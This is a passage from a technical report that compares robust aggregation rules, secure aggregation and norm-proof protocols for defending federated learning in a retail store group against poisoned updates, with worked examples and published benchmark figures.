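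Down-weighting, which FLTrust and CRAFT both use, avoids that jump but leaves a suspicious store with some influence, which can add up. If a compromised store's weight falls from 5% to 1% under a norm bound of 2, the store can still move the model by 0.02 per round, or 5 over 250 rounds. Honest training would have to undo more than 0.4% of the attacker's accumulated shift each round to keep the model from moving that far. An honest seasonal store with the same low score would lose four fifths of its influence for as long as the score stayed low.

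Holding an update for review suits cases where a mistake would be expensive, such as a drop in recall on gift-card fraud. The coordinator leaves the update out of the current round while a reviewer looks for an explanation. The reviewer should check the store's promotions, returns and software changes against the franchisor's independent records, since the franchisee may be the attacker. The 24 false alarms a year in the example with separate limits would mean about one review every two weeks.

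An update held for review goes out of date once the shared model changes, so a store that passes review should train again from the current version. If the review isn't finished in time, the update should stay out, because otherwise an attacker could get it accepted just by waiting. Missing one round does very little harm to an honest store. If the same store is held for several rounds in a row, the group should find the cause or change the limit, since by then the store's customers are using a model that is no longer trained on their data.

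## Choosing how to combine the updates

A plain average is often good enough for combining the updates that pass the coordinator's checks. A norm bound greatly reduces the risk that one corrupted update will badly degrade the model for everyone. That risk is the usual argument for replacing the average, and *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (2026) repeats it.

Replacing the average makes the most sense when one attacker may control several nodes and honest nodes send similar updates. A franchisee with four of the 20 stores can move an average of bounded updates by 0.4 per round, which may be too much. But if honest stores send very different updates, a rule that ignores extreme updates also ignores some honest ones.

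*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) found that tests with idealised participation and similar nodes substantially overestimate the risk of poisoning. The gap was especially visible on tabular data, the kind a retailer would use to detect fraud. The finding applies somewhat less to a store group, whose nodes take part in every round, as they do in the idealised tests.

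### Four alternatives to the average

The **coordinate-wise median** treats each parameter separately. The coordinator sorts the $n$ values it received for parameter $j$ and keeps the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even:

$$\hat{\Delta}[j] = \text{median}\big(\Delta_1[j], \dots, \Delta_n[j]\big)$$

The **trimmed mean** also works parameter by parameter. It drops the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values and averages the rest:

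$$\hat{\Delta}[j] = \frac{1}{n-2c} \sum_{k \in U_j} \Delta_k[j]$$

where $U_j$ is the set of nodes whose values remain. The coordinator has to choose $c$, which should be at least the number of nodes an attacker might control.

**Krum** selects one node's whole update and discards all the others. It needs an assumed number of attackers, $f$:

1. The coordinator computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
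2. For each update, it adds up the distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest others.
3. It uses the update with the smallest total.

The **geometric median** is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \arg\min_v \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert v - \Delta_k \rVert$$

No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the coordinator starts with the average of the updates as its estimate. It then weights each update by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeats.

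| Rule | Bad nodes tolerated, of $n$ | Of 20 | Of 5 | Computing cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Fewer than half | 9 | 2 | $n$ |
| Trimmed mean | $c$, which must be less than half | Up to 9 | Up to 2 | $n$, plus sorting |
| Krum | $(n-3)/2$, rounded down | 8 | 1 | $n^2$ |
| Geometric median | Fewer than half | 9 | 2 | $n$, for each repetition |

All four costs also grow with the number of parameters, but none is a serious burden with 20 stores.

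"Tolerated" means only that the attackers cannot move the result arbitrarily far. If nine of 20 nodes send enormous values, the median is the average of the two highest honest values, which is within the honest range but may be a poor summary of it.

### One parameter at five nodes

Suppose five nodes send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −20 for one parameter, and the last one is an attacker. The mean is −3.16, which moves the shared model in the wrong direction. The median is 1.0, and so is the trimmed mean with $c = 1$, which drops the lowest and highest values, −20 and 1.2.

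If the −20 were instead 4.0 from an honest store with unusual customers, the mean would be 1.64, but the median and the trimmed mean would both be 1.1. Using either of them would discard nearly everything learned from that store's data.

| Rule | Attacker sends −20 | Honest store sends 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.16 | 1.64 |
| Mean after clipping to 2 | 0.44 | 1.24 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, $c = 1$ | 1.0 | 1.1 |
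| Krum, $f = 1$ | 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) | 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With a single parameter, the geometric median equals the ordinary median. The repeated averaging used to compute it starts at −3.16, moves to −0.19 and then 0.72, and approaches 1.0.

The clipped mean here is calculated as if this parameter were the whole update. Under attack, it is farther than the median from 1.05, the average of the four honest values, but it keeps more of the information from the unusual store.

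A coordinator that receives 4.0 can't distinguish an honest but unusual store from a malicious one. The right answer is 1.64 if the store is honest and 1.05 if it is malicious, so any formula's output will be wrong by at least 0.295, half the difference, in one of the two cases.

### What happens when honest nodes differ

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this dilemma into a theorem. They call an aggregation rule robust if its expected squared error satisfies

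$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{\Delta} - \bar{\Delta} \rVert^2 \le A\,\frac{f}{n}\,\rho^2$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average of the honest updates, $A$ is a constant that depends on the rule, and $\rho^2$ limits the expected squared distance between two honest updates. If honest updates lie twice as far apart, the possible error doubles. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every training method is left with an error proportional to the share of attackers and to the squared differences between honest nodes, however long it trains.

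An exception is when the model is large enough to fit every node's data, because honest updates then all shrink towards zero as training converges, and attackers stand out. This condition probably doesn't hold for sales forecasts, because random variation in sales keeps any model from fitting every store unless it memorises the records.

Robust rules can fail without an attacker. Suppose ten of 19 honest stores send +1 and the other nine send −1. The mean is about 0.05, but the median, Krum and the geometric median all give +1, so the nine stores have no influence on the result.

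Taking the median or a trimmed mean is especially likely to stop the model from learning about products that few stores sell. If only six of 20 stores stock a regional cheese, the other 14 send zero for the parameters that describe it, so the median is always zero and the model never learns to recommend it. A trimmed mean with $c = 2$ has the same effect on a product that only two stores sell. The median would also remove a backdoor that one store hides in parameters no other store changes. It gives much less protection against a backdoor spread over parameters that every store changes, because the attacker's values can stay within the range of the honest stores' values.

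### What happens with many parameters

An attacker can shift the output of a coordinate-wise rule slightly in every parameter at once, and the shifts add up. A shift of 0.01 in each of 10,000 parameters has a total norm of $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$. With a million parameters, the norm is 10, which is five times the norm bound in the running example. The coordinator can also clip the combined update, but clipping would not correct its direction.

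*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that, without stronger assumptions about the data, the error of the median and the trimmed mean must grow with the square root of the number of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both rules and proved that, under such assumptions, the trimmed mean's error is close to the best possible. The median needs weaker assumptions, but the bound on its error has an extra term that is larger when each node has few records.

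Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee for the median also gets worse with more parameters, but they suspect this comes from how they measure the differences between updates. Krum's guarantee does not have this problem, but in their experiments the median often did better than Krum, and the geometric median did better than both.

### Averaging small groups first

Karimireddy and colleagues use bucketing to deal with differences between honest nodes. In each round, the coordinator shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the group averages. If the groups are pairs, then in the example with ten stores at +1 and nine at −1, about half of the pairs contain one of each and average to zero. The median of the group averages is almost always zero, which is close to the true mean.

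The next table shows accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits when the nodes had very different data. The first two columns of results come from 20 honest nodes. In the other two, five of 25 nodes were attackers that all copied one honest node's update, which Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack. This gives that node too much influence, and the coordinator cannot tell the copies from honest updates.

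| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, in pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Without an attacker, models trained with the median or the geometric median learned only the two or three most common digits unless the coordinator grouped the updates. When the nodes had similar data, the models scored at least 97.7% with all five rules.

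Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues recommend most strongly, limits how far each update may lie from a guess $v$ at the true average:

$$\hat{\Delta} = v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} (\Delta_k - v)\, \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k - v \rVert}\right)$$

If $v$ is zero, this is exactly averaging with a norm bound of $\tau$. The most successful of the four robust rules is therefore closely related to the bounded average that the group already has. But it did not clearly beat the plain average in these tests, and was slightly worse under the mimic attack. The limit $\tau$ also has to suit the data, and Karimireddy and colleagues leave open how to set it automatically.

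Bucketing also helps attackers, because one bad update contaminates its whole group. Without bucketing, the median of 20 nodes' updates can withstand nine attackers. With the nodes in pairs, it still tolerates four, who can contaminate at most four of the ten pairs. But five attackers land in five different pairs in about 52% of rounds, and the median then fails.

Bucketing also does little for a single unusual store. You can split the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0 into two pairs and a single value in 15 ways. The median of the group averages is 1.11 on average across those splits, barely above the median of 1.1 without grouping, because the group containing 4.0 is still the outlier.

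*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that an unlucky shuffle in bucketing may put similar nodes together and leave the groups as different as before. Its alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. This estimated the honest average with consistently lower error than bucketing. But in the five-node example with $f = 1$, the four ordinary values all become 1.05, so the median is 1.05 and the unusual store's update no longer affects it.

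### FoundationFL: old rules with copied updates

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, answer no. They argue that the median and the trimmed mean are good enough if the coordinator first makes the set of updates more uniform. Their method, FoundationFL, has five steps:

1. For each parameter, the coordinator finds the highest and lowest values that any node sent. These form two artificial extreme updates.
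2. It measures each real update's distance to both extremes and records the smaller distance as the update's score.
3. It selects the update with the highest score, the one furthest from the extremes.
4. It adds copies of this update to the list, normally half as many copies as there are nodes.
5. It applies the median or the trimmed mean to the longer list.

Fang and colleagues tested it on six datasets with 20 to 100 nodes, all taking part in every round and 20% of them malicious. Two of the datasets are particularly relevant here: CelebA, where the model decides whether a person in a photo is smiling, with 20 nodes, and the Purchase shopping records, with 40. The table shows test error with no attack and under the Trim attack, in which malicious nodes send values at or beyond the extremes of the honest nodes' values to push each parameter the wrong way.

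| Data and attack | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | FoundationFL with trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, none | 23% | 31% | 31% | 23% |
| CelebA, Trim attack | 44% | 46% | 48% | 23% |
| Purchase, none | 17% | 23% | 21% | 17% |
| Purchase, Trim attack | 60% | 48% | 47% | 21% |

The standard rules lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points on these datasets even without an attack. On CelebA, they were slightly worse than the plain average under attack too. FoundationFL avoided nearly all of this loss of accuracy. On the handwritten digits, it kept the error at or below 12% with 45% of the nodes compromised.

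FoundationFL also kept the success rates of backdoor attacks at about 3% or lower. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor attack that enlarged its updates succeeded 96% of the time against both the median and the trimmed mean. But a norm bound would have shortened those updates, so the test doesn't show how much FoundationFL adds to a system that already uses a norm bound.

The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the method as Fang and colleagues use it. Their proof assumes that the additional updates come from clean data held by the coordinator, but in practice the coordinator copies a node's update, and that node could be malicious. For example, if three honest nodes send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and two attackers send −20 and −9, the extremes are −20 and 1.1. The value furthest from both is −9, so the coordinator copies it. Adding two copies makes the median −9, whereas the median of the original five values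 is 0.9. None of the 12 attacks that Fang and colleagues describe targets the selection step in this way.

### Later tests that contradict it

In their tests of FedGraM, Wu and colleagues compared FoundationFL with the older rules on CIFAR-10, again sampling 50 of 500 nodes per round. The next table gives the highest accuracy each rule reached when the nodes' data differed moderately. The "A little is enough" attack shifts each value in an update slightly away from the mean of the honest updates. The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks push the model in the direction opposite to training while keeping the poisoned update close to honest ones.

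| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Geometric median | FoundationFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little is enough | 67% | 57% | 63% | 70% | 64% |
| Trim attack | 39% | 66% | 72% | 71% | 71% |
| Min-Max | 49% | 61% | 73% | 72% | 65% |
| Min-Sum | 18% | 66% | 15% | 12% | 39% |

FoundationFL scored higher than the ordinary trimmed mean against three of these attacks but 27 percentage points lower against Min-Sum. Across three levels of heterogeneity, it scored 30% to 39% against Min-Sum, compared with 58% to 67% for the trimmed mean.

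One possible explanation is that FoundationFL copied one of the attackers' updates. A typical round had five malicious updates among 50. If the coordinator added 25 copies of one of them, 30 of the 75 updates would be malicious, far more than a trimmed mean set for five attackers can remove. Wu and colleagues don't report which updates the coordinator copied.

The two teams may also have run different attacks under the same name. In Fang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, Min-Sum barely affected plain averaging, which kept 77% accuracy even with twice the share of attackers. Wu and colleagues also print a formula for Min-Sum that differs from Fang and colleagues' description. Their result still shows that adding copies can make a robust rule worse. The geometric median's fall from 72% to 12% between two similar attacks shows that choosing a rule based on one test is risky.

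*FUSE* (2026) reports equally poor results for the standard rules. Under the worst attack tested on CIFAR-10, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum reached only 12% to 22% accuracy, while random guessing would give 10%. The study used fairness-weighted training, which gives more influence to nodes with high errors, so the exact figures may not apply to equally weighted stores. Each comparison also rests on two to five pairs of runs. Raj P V and colleagues note that differences in datasets, attacks and metrics make defences hard to compare.

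### Which rule suits which group

The safest default for a varied store group is a bounded average with equal weights. The more elaborate rules discard some information from honest stores every week, and none has a consistent enough record to justify that loss. The table suggests starting points. In it, stores are "similar" if a robust rule doesn't reduce any store's accuracy much when all of them are honest.

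| Nodes | Nodes one attacker may control | Similar stores | Very different stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | Bounded average, or trimmed mean with $c = 1$ | Bounded average |
| 20 | 4, with one owner | Trimmed mean with $c = 4$ | One update per owner, then bounded average |
| 20 | 5 to 9 | Median or geometric median, without bucketing | No dependable rule |
| 3 to 5 | 1 | Median | Bounded average, with manual review |
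| 2 | 1 | Reference set | Reference set |

The coordinator can combine each owner's stores into one update before aggregation, a form of bucketing that doesn't spread contamination between owners. If one franchisee owns four stores and every other store has a separate owner, the coordinator has 17 updates to combine, at most one of which is malicious. With a norm bound of 2, the franchisee can move the model by up to 0.12 per round instead of 0.4. The disadvantage is that an honest franchisee's four stores also count as one.

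Krum is a poor choice for most retail groups because it uses one store's update and discards the other 19. The geometric median with updates grouped in pairs is worth trying for a varied group with up to four compromised nodes, but relying on it alone is unwise because it fails badly under the Min-Sum attack.

The group should replay past records with no attacker under each candidate rule, and compare each store's error with its error under the bounded average. The software library *ByzFL* (2025) includes robust rules, bucketing, nearest-neighbour mixing and clipping. It can also search for the attack strength that most damages a chosen rule.

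In a group of five stores, a single unusual store can look exactly like an attack. The median is reasonable if all five stores are alike. Otherwise, a person reviewing five updates a week is more reliable than a formula. With three stores, the median still limits one attacker, but only to the range between the two honest values. If the honest stores send 1.0 and 4.0, the attacker can choose any result between them. With two stores, the median is the same as the average, and conflicting updates don't show which store is honest. The coordinator then needs trusted data of its own, or the two stores should train separately.

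## Checking updates the coordinator cannot see

Secure aggregation protects the stores' data by hiding individual updates, so the coordinator can no longer clip, score or refuse them individually. Cryptographic proofs can restore part of this control, mainly the ability to enforce the norm bound.

### What an update can reveal

Suppose a simple fraud model has one weight for the refund amount, one for the number of items, and a constant. If a store takes one training step on a single refund, each entry of its update is the matching feature times the same unknown factor. The constant's feature is always 1, so the last entry is the factor. An update of $(18.55,\ 1.5,\ 0.5)$ must therefore come from a refund of $18.55/0.5 = 37.10$ euros for $1.5/0.5 = 3$ items.

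An update computed from thousands of refunds mixes them together, which makes them much harder to recover exactly. Still, *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers have reconstructed sensitive training data from the updates of real neural networks. An update to a recommendation model also shows which products a store sold, because the store changes only the embeddings of products in its own data.

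### Masks that cancel in the sum

In secure aggregation, every pair of nodes agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One node of the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Node $k$ sends

$$y_k = \Delta_k + \sum_{j>k} r_{kj} - \sum_{j<k} r_{jk} \pmod{M}$$

where $r_{kj}$ is the mask that nodes $k$ and $j$ share. "Modulo $M$" means adding or subtracting $M$ until the result lies between 0 and $M-1$. Nodes first scale and round their updates to whole numbers, and they use a separate mask for every parameter.

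Here is one parameter at three nodes, with $M = 100$. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 65, and B and C share 82.

| Node | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40, +65 | 10 |
| B | 7 | −40, +82 | 49 |
| C | 3 | −65, −82 | 56 |

The three numbers add up to 115, which is 15 modulo 100, the same as the sum of the real updates, $5 + 7 + 3$. The coordinator learns nothing about A's update from the number 10 alone, because with random masks every update from 0 to 99 could have produced it. Unfortunately, the masks would also hide a poisoned update. If A sent 50 instead of 5, the coordinator would receive 55, which looks just as random as 10.

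With only two nodes, the method hides nothing from the participants, because each can work out the sum from the new shared model and subtract its own update to get the other's. In a group of 20 stores, a franchisee with four learns only the sum of the other 16. But if only one of those 16 sells a regional cheese, the sum's entries for that cheese come from that store alone. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) puts the minimum number of nodes for acceptable privacy and accuracy between 100 and 10,000, depending on the application, which is well above the size of a store group.

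If C disconnects before sending its number, the coordinator has $10 + 49 = 59$ instead of 12, because C's masks no longer cancel. A and B can fix this by revealing the masks they shared with C, since $59 - 65 - 82$ is 12 modulo 100. But if C's number then arrives late, the coordinator can use the same masks to uncover C's update, because $56 + 65 + 82$ is 3 modulo 100. Established protocols prevent this by giving each node a second mask of its own.

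### Proving that a hidden update is short

A node can prove that its update is within the norm bound without showing it. The proof starts with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the number inside, and the node cannot change it later. A common form is

$$c = g^{w} h^{r}$$

where $w$ is the number, $r$ is a random number that hides it, and $g$ and $h$ are public values from a mathematical group in which reversing exponentiation is infeasible. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so the coordinator can add up numbers it cannot read.

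A range proof then shows that the number in a commitment lies between two limits. Bell and colleagues build theirs from sums of squares. To show that $x$ lies between 0 and 15, the node computes $c = x(15 - x)$, which is negative exactly when $x$ is outside the range. If $c$ is not negative, $4c + 1$ is always the sum of three squares. For example, $x = 5$ gives $4c + 1 = 201 = 14^2 + 2^2 + 1^2$, while $x = 17$ gives −135, which cannot be a sum of squares. The node proves that it knows three squares that add up to $4c + 1$, without revealing them.

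RoFL combines these tools into a proof of the norm:

1. The node shortens its own update to the bound, rounds the entries and commits to each one.
2. It proves that every entry is small.
3. It commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares match the entries.
4. It proves that the squares add up to no more than the square of the norm bound.

Without the second step, a node could exploit the modular arithmetic. Modulo 100, 20 squared is 400, which reduces to 0, so the oversized update $(20,\ 1)$ would appear to have a norm of 1. The enormous modulus used in real systems doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can choose enormous entries too.

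Rounding can push an honest update's norm slightly over the bound. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical scaling in which a norm of 1 becomes $2^{15}$, or 32,768. Rounding a million entries to the nearest whole number could then add up to 500 to the norm, about 1.5%, so honest nodes should clip their updates to a little below the bound.

### RoFL, EIFFeL, ACORN and PINE

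RoFL and ACORN both use a single coordinator and can check either an update's norm or the size of each entry. In RoFL, a node commits to every entry separately, so with 262,000 parameters each node sends 75 MB for a norm proof, 72 times as much as an unprotected update. ACORN packs the whole update into one short commitment, so the proof added at most 5% to the data that nodes sent in end-to-end tests.

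The table gives the seconds per training round with masks alone and with a norm proof. The RoFL figures cover the whole round with 48 nodes. The ACORN figures cover one node's work, including training, but not the coordinator's checking. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the two largest RoFL figures for norm proofs.

| Parameters | RoFL, masks only | RoFL, norm proof | ACORN, masks only | ACORN, norm proof |
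|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 2 | 131 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 62,000 | 2 | 280 | 0.9 | 19 |
| 273,000 | 21 | 2,250 | 21 | 100 |
| 818,000 | 881 | 5,623 | 285 | 520 |

This overhead would be a serious problem for phones, but a store that trains once a week can spare half an hour. Very large models would still be a problem. In ACORN, a node needed about five minutes for a million parameters, and the time grows in proportion to the model's size, so a billion would take more than three days.

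RoFL can limit individual entries without checking all of them. After the nodes have committed to their updates, the coordinator picks a random sample of entries and asks for proofs of only those. If at least 0.5% of an attacker's entries are too large, checking about 3,700 of them misses the attack less than once in 100 million tries. Sampling doesn't work for the norm, because a single unchecked entry is enough for the modular trick. A limit on entries is also cruder than a norm bound. To guarantee a norm of at most 2 with 10,000 parameters, the coordinator would have to limit every entry to 0.02, which an honest store might exceed after a promotion on one product.

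*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the nodes check each other's updates. Each node splits its update and a proof that the update is valid into pieces, and sends one piece to every other node. A few pieces reveal nothing about the update, but together the nodes can verify the proof and add up the valid updates. EIFFeL can enforce any rule that can be written as a formula on a single update, including a minimum cosine similarity with a trusted update. The rule and its settings must be public, so an attacker knows the exact direction of the trusted update. The security proof holds for up to five malicious nodes among 20.

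EIFFeL scales badly to large groups. With 100 nodes, ten of them malicious, and only 10,000 parameters, each node handled 132 MB per round. The amount of data per node grows with the number of nodes multiplied by the number of malicious nodes EIFFeL has to withstand, so 20 stores guarding against four attackers would handle only about 11 MB each. For larger models, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compress the updates first. Compressing 273,000 parameters into 10,000 numbers lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images by about 7%.

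PINE needs two servers. Each node splits every entry of its update into two random numbers that add up to it, for example 5 into 62 and 43 modulo 100, and sends one to each server. The servers can jointly check the sum of squares without seeing the entries. However, an attacker could choose entries so large that this sum exceeds the modulus and wraps around to a small number. To catch this, the servers multiply each entry by a random choice of −1, 0 or 1 and add up the results. This total is likely to be large if the true sum of squares exceeds the modulus, and small if the update is honest. The servers repeat this several times, and the node has to prove only that these totals are small, not that every entry is. The check adds 22% more data for 10,000 parameters and 0.5% for a million, compared with over 1,500% for earlier exact methods.

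| System | What it can check | Main trust assumption | After a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Norm or entry size | The coordinator checks honestly | The round may have to restart |
| ACORN-detect | Norm or entry size | The coordinator checks honestly | The round has to restart |
| EIFFeL | Any public rule for one update | Fewer than a third of nodes are malicious | The other updates still count |
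| PINE | Norm | The two servers don't collude | The other updates still count |

RoFL's entry in the last column is disputed. Lycklama and colleagues say the coordinator discards an invalid update, but Roy Chowdhury and colleagues object that the masks cancel only if every update is in the sum. On phones, an attacker could block training indefinitely by repeatedly sending invalid updates. A franchisor would see which store's norm proof failed and could rerun the round without that store. A store that tampers with its masks is harder to find, because ACORN-detect checks all nodes' masks together.

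A second version, ACORN-robust, identifies such nodes and removes their updates, but Bell and colleagues did not benchmark it. It needs more rounds of messages as the group grows. *Armadillo* offers similar protection with a fixed number of rounds, which matters less for 20 stores than for thousands of phones.

PINE assumes two independent servers, which Lycklama and colleagues point out is hard to achieve in practice. The servers would not be independent if the franchisor ran both, but a franchisee association or an auditor could run the second. Rothblum and colleagues report that the two-server approach was already the basis of a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2023, so such a system could eventually be easier to buy than to build.

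Some newer work deals with a dishonest coordinator instead. *EIFL* (2026) lets nodes detect a coordinator that returns a forged result. In tests with 20 nodes, this took each node roughly 0.7 to 1.4 seconds of computation per round. A coordinator can also send one node a model altered to extract its data. Bell and colleagues recommend that nodes compare fingerprints of the model they received. A register like the one Turazza and colleagues built could support this comparison.

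### A short update can still be poisoned

A norm proof shows only that an update's norm is within the bound. It doesn't show that the store trained honestly, so an attacker can scale a backdoored update to fit the bound and still produce a valid proof.

Lycklama and colleagues tested how much this matters with one attacker among 30 nodes, which took part in every round and tried to make a digit model read 7s as 1s. A norm bound of 1 prevented this for ordinary 7s with hardly any loss of accuracy. Attacks on rare inputs, such as European-style 7s, still worked under norm bounds. Adding an artificial pixel pattern to ordinary pictures made them behave like rare inputs too. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for why norm bounds did better in Naseri and colleagues' tests than in *Hammer and Anvil*, since the triggers probably differed in this way.

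They consider persistent attacks on rare inputs a lesser concern for phones, because an attacker would have to control more than 1% of a very large population. In a group of 20 stores, a single store is 5% of the population.

Hidden updates also deprive the coordinator of its log of norms, and after an incident it has no individual updates to examine.

### A 2026 protocol for fraud detection across banks

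*Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (Panth and Nigam, 2026) proposes a protocol, DSFL, for banks that cannot pool their transactions. It divides the banks into random groups in every round, and each bank shares masks only with its own group, so the number of masks grows in proportion to the number of banks, not the square of that number. With the recommended group size of 20, a retailer with 20 stores would have a single group and gain nothing from the division.

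The threat model includes a coordinator that follows the protocol but tries to read the updates, banks that send malicious updates, and up to 30% of banks dropping out during a round. Panth and Nigam describe an "honest-majority" condition, but it only requires that fewer than $m - 1$ of the $m$ banks in a group collude, so in a group of 20, up to 18 could collude. The condition protects an honest bank's privacy but doesn't limit how many banks can poison the model.

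Each bank also sends an integrity tag. After the banks have committed to their updates, the coordinator announces a random multiplier for each parameter. The tag is the sum of the masked entries, each times its multiplier, and the coordinator checks that it matches the update. If the multiplier is 7 in the example with three nodes, A's honest masked update of 10 has the tag 70. A's poisoned update has a masked value of 55 and the tag 385, or 85 modulo 100. Both updates pass the check because each matches its tag.

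Panth and Nigam acknowledge that the tags do not catch a harmful update that matches its tag. That includes nearly every attack in this report, even model replacement, because DSFL has no norm bound. The coordinator could compute the tag itself, since it has both the masked update and the multipliers, so the tag provides little more protection than an ordinary signature. In the experiment, DSFL rejected a malformed update in round 10 and training continued, but an attacker who calculated the tag correctly would not have triggered the check.

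The privacy protection also has gaps. DSFL has no second mask, so the coordinator can read an update that arrives after its sender has been declared missing. The formula for assigning banks to groups doesn't ensure equal sizes. If 20 stores used it to form four groups, there would be about an 8% chance per round that some store would be alone in its group and therefore have no masks.

The tests used ten simulated banks on one machine and a public set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The shared model caught 91% of frauds, compared with an average of 68% for models that each bank trained alone. The test data contained only about 98 frauds, and Panth and Nigam do not report how many genuine transactions the model would have blocked. The extra work took each bank less than 0.1 seconds per round. For 1,000 banks, they estimate 12.4 seconds per round, compared with 85 for standard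 secure aggregation and 421 for an older form of encryption. They extrapolated all three figures from ten banks and assumed an ideal network.

### Revealing the sums of small groups

A coordinator can keep some control without proofs by dividing nodes into small groups (bucketing) and running secure aggregation separately in each. Individual updates stay masked, but the coordinator sees each group's average and can clip it, test it on a reference set or take the median across groups.

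If each group has $s$ of the $n$ nodes and the coordinator clips the group averages to $C$, one attacker can move the shared model by up to

$$\frac{s}{n}\,C$$

per round, since a large enough update takes over its whole group's average. With five groups of four stores and a bound of 2, this is 0.4, four times the limit with visible updates. Honest updates partly cancel within a group, so the group could probably use a somewhat tighter bound.

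Reshuffling the groups every round also helps to find the attacker. A given honest store lands in the attacker's group with a probability of 3/19. After three rounds in which one group looks clearly wrong, the expected number of honest stores that were in the suspicious group every time is

$$19 \times \left(\frac{3}{19}\right)^3 \approx 0.07$$

so usually only the compromised store remains. This works for crude attacks and faults, but a careful attacker would not make the group's average look wrong. Smaller groups also give less privacy, and over many rounds the coordinator could estimate how a store with consistently unusual customers differs from the others.

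### FPP: one attacker and 11 honest clients

Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, try to identify attackers from the combined update alone. They tested their system, FPP, with 12 nodes. Each round has three steps:

1. The coordinator picks nine nodes, favouring those with a good reputation, and asks each for the shared model's error on its own data.
2. If the average error is more than 25% above that of the last approved model, the coordinator restores that model and multiplies the reputation of every node that trained in the previous round by 0.85. Otherwise it approves the new model and multiplies their reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.
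3. The six nodes with the highest errors train, and the coordinator receives only the sum of their updates.

An honest node occasionally trains alongside the attacker and loses reputation, but regains it in later rounds. When one attacker sent random noise, FPP reached nearly 80% accuracy, about the same as without an attack, while plain averaging failed completely. FPP also recovered when the attacker reversed its updates. The attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, while the honest nodes' reputations stayed at 0.85 or above.

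The data were synthetic, with ten features and six classes. The trimmed mean scored about 60% with no attacker but nearly 80% with one, an odd result that is unexplained. Assumpcao and Villas leave backdoors to future work.

An attacker who knows these settings can evade them in several ways. An attack in every second round a node joins leaves its reputation good, because each pair of rounds multiplies it by $0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$. The attacker can also raise the error gradually, because each approved model becomes the standard for the next. Three increases of 25% would nearly double the error without triggering the check.

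Nodes can also lie about their errors. If eight honest nodes report an error of 0.8, one liar can report slightly more than 2.6 and push the average above the limit. The coordinator then discards a good model and punishes the nodes that trained it. The same lie gets the attacker selected for training, because FPP prefers nodes with high errors. Using the median of the reported errors would prevent one liar from forcing a rollback, but the liar could still get selected.

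FPP also depends on training with different subsets of nodes. If all 20 stores trained every week, every reputation would rise and fall together.

### Trusted hardware, or a coordinator that may look

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change. In a process called remote attestation, the processor signs a fingerprint of the program, and another computer can check this signature before it trusts the results.

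If every store trained in an enclave, the coordinator could refuse updates from altered training code. This would stop a franchisee from editing an update, but not from feeding false refunds to the genuine code. The franchisee also physically controls the machine, which makes hardware attacks easier. Panth and Nigam mention Intel's enclave technology, SGX, only as future work for protecting the exchange of masks from a compromised operating system.

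Putting the enclave at the coordinator would probably be more useful. Stores would check the fingerprint of the aggregation program and then send it their encrypted updates. The program could clip the updates, compare their directions and apply a trimmed mean, while head-office staff saw only the results. The group would need only one trusted machine but would still have to decide who may approve new versions of the program.

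The simplest alternative is to let the coordinator see the updates under contract. The contract could limit access to a few named people, forbid attempts to reconstruct records, and require deletion after a fixed period long enough to investigate an attack discovered months later. Stores should encrypt their updates in transit, and the coordinator should never pass one store's update to another.

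### When a corporate group needs hidden updates

For most retail groups, hiding updates from the coordinator weakens security more than it improves privacy. The first step is to establish whether an update would reveal anything the coordinator may not know. A company that owns all its stores can usually look up their sales and refunds. A franchisor that receives detailed sales figures for royalties learns little more from an update, and a contract can cover whatever extra it does learn.

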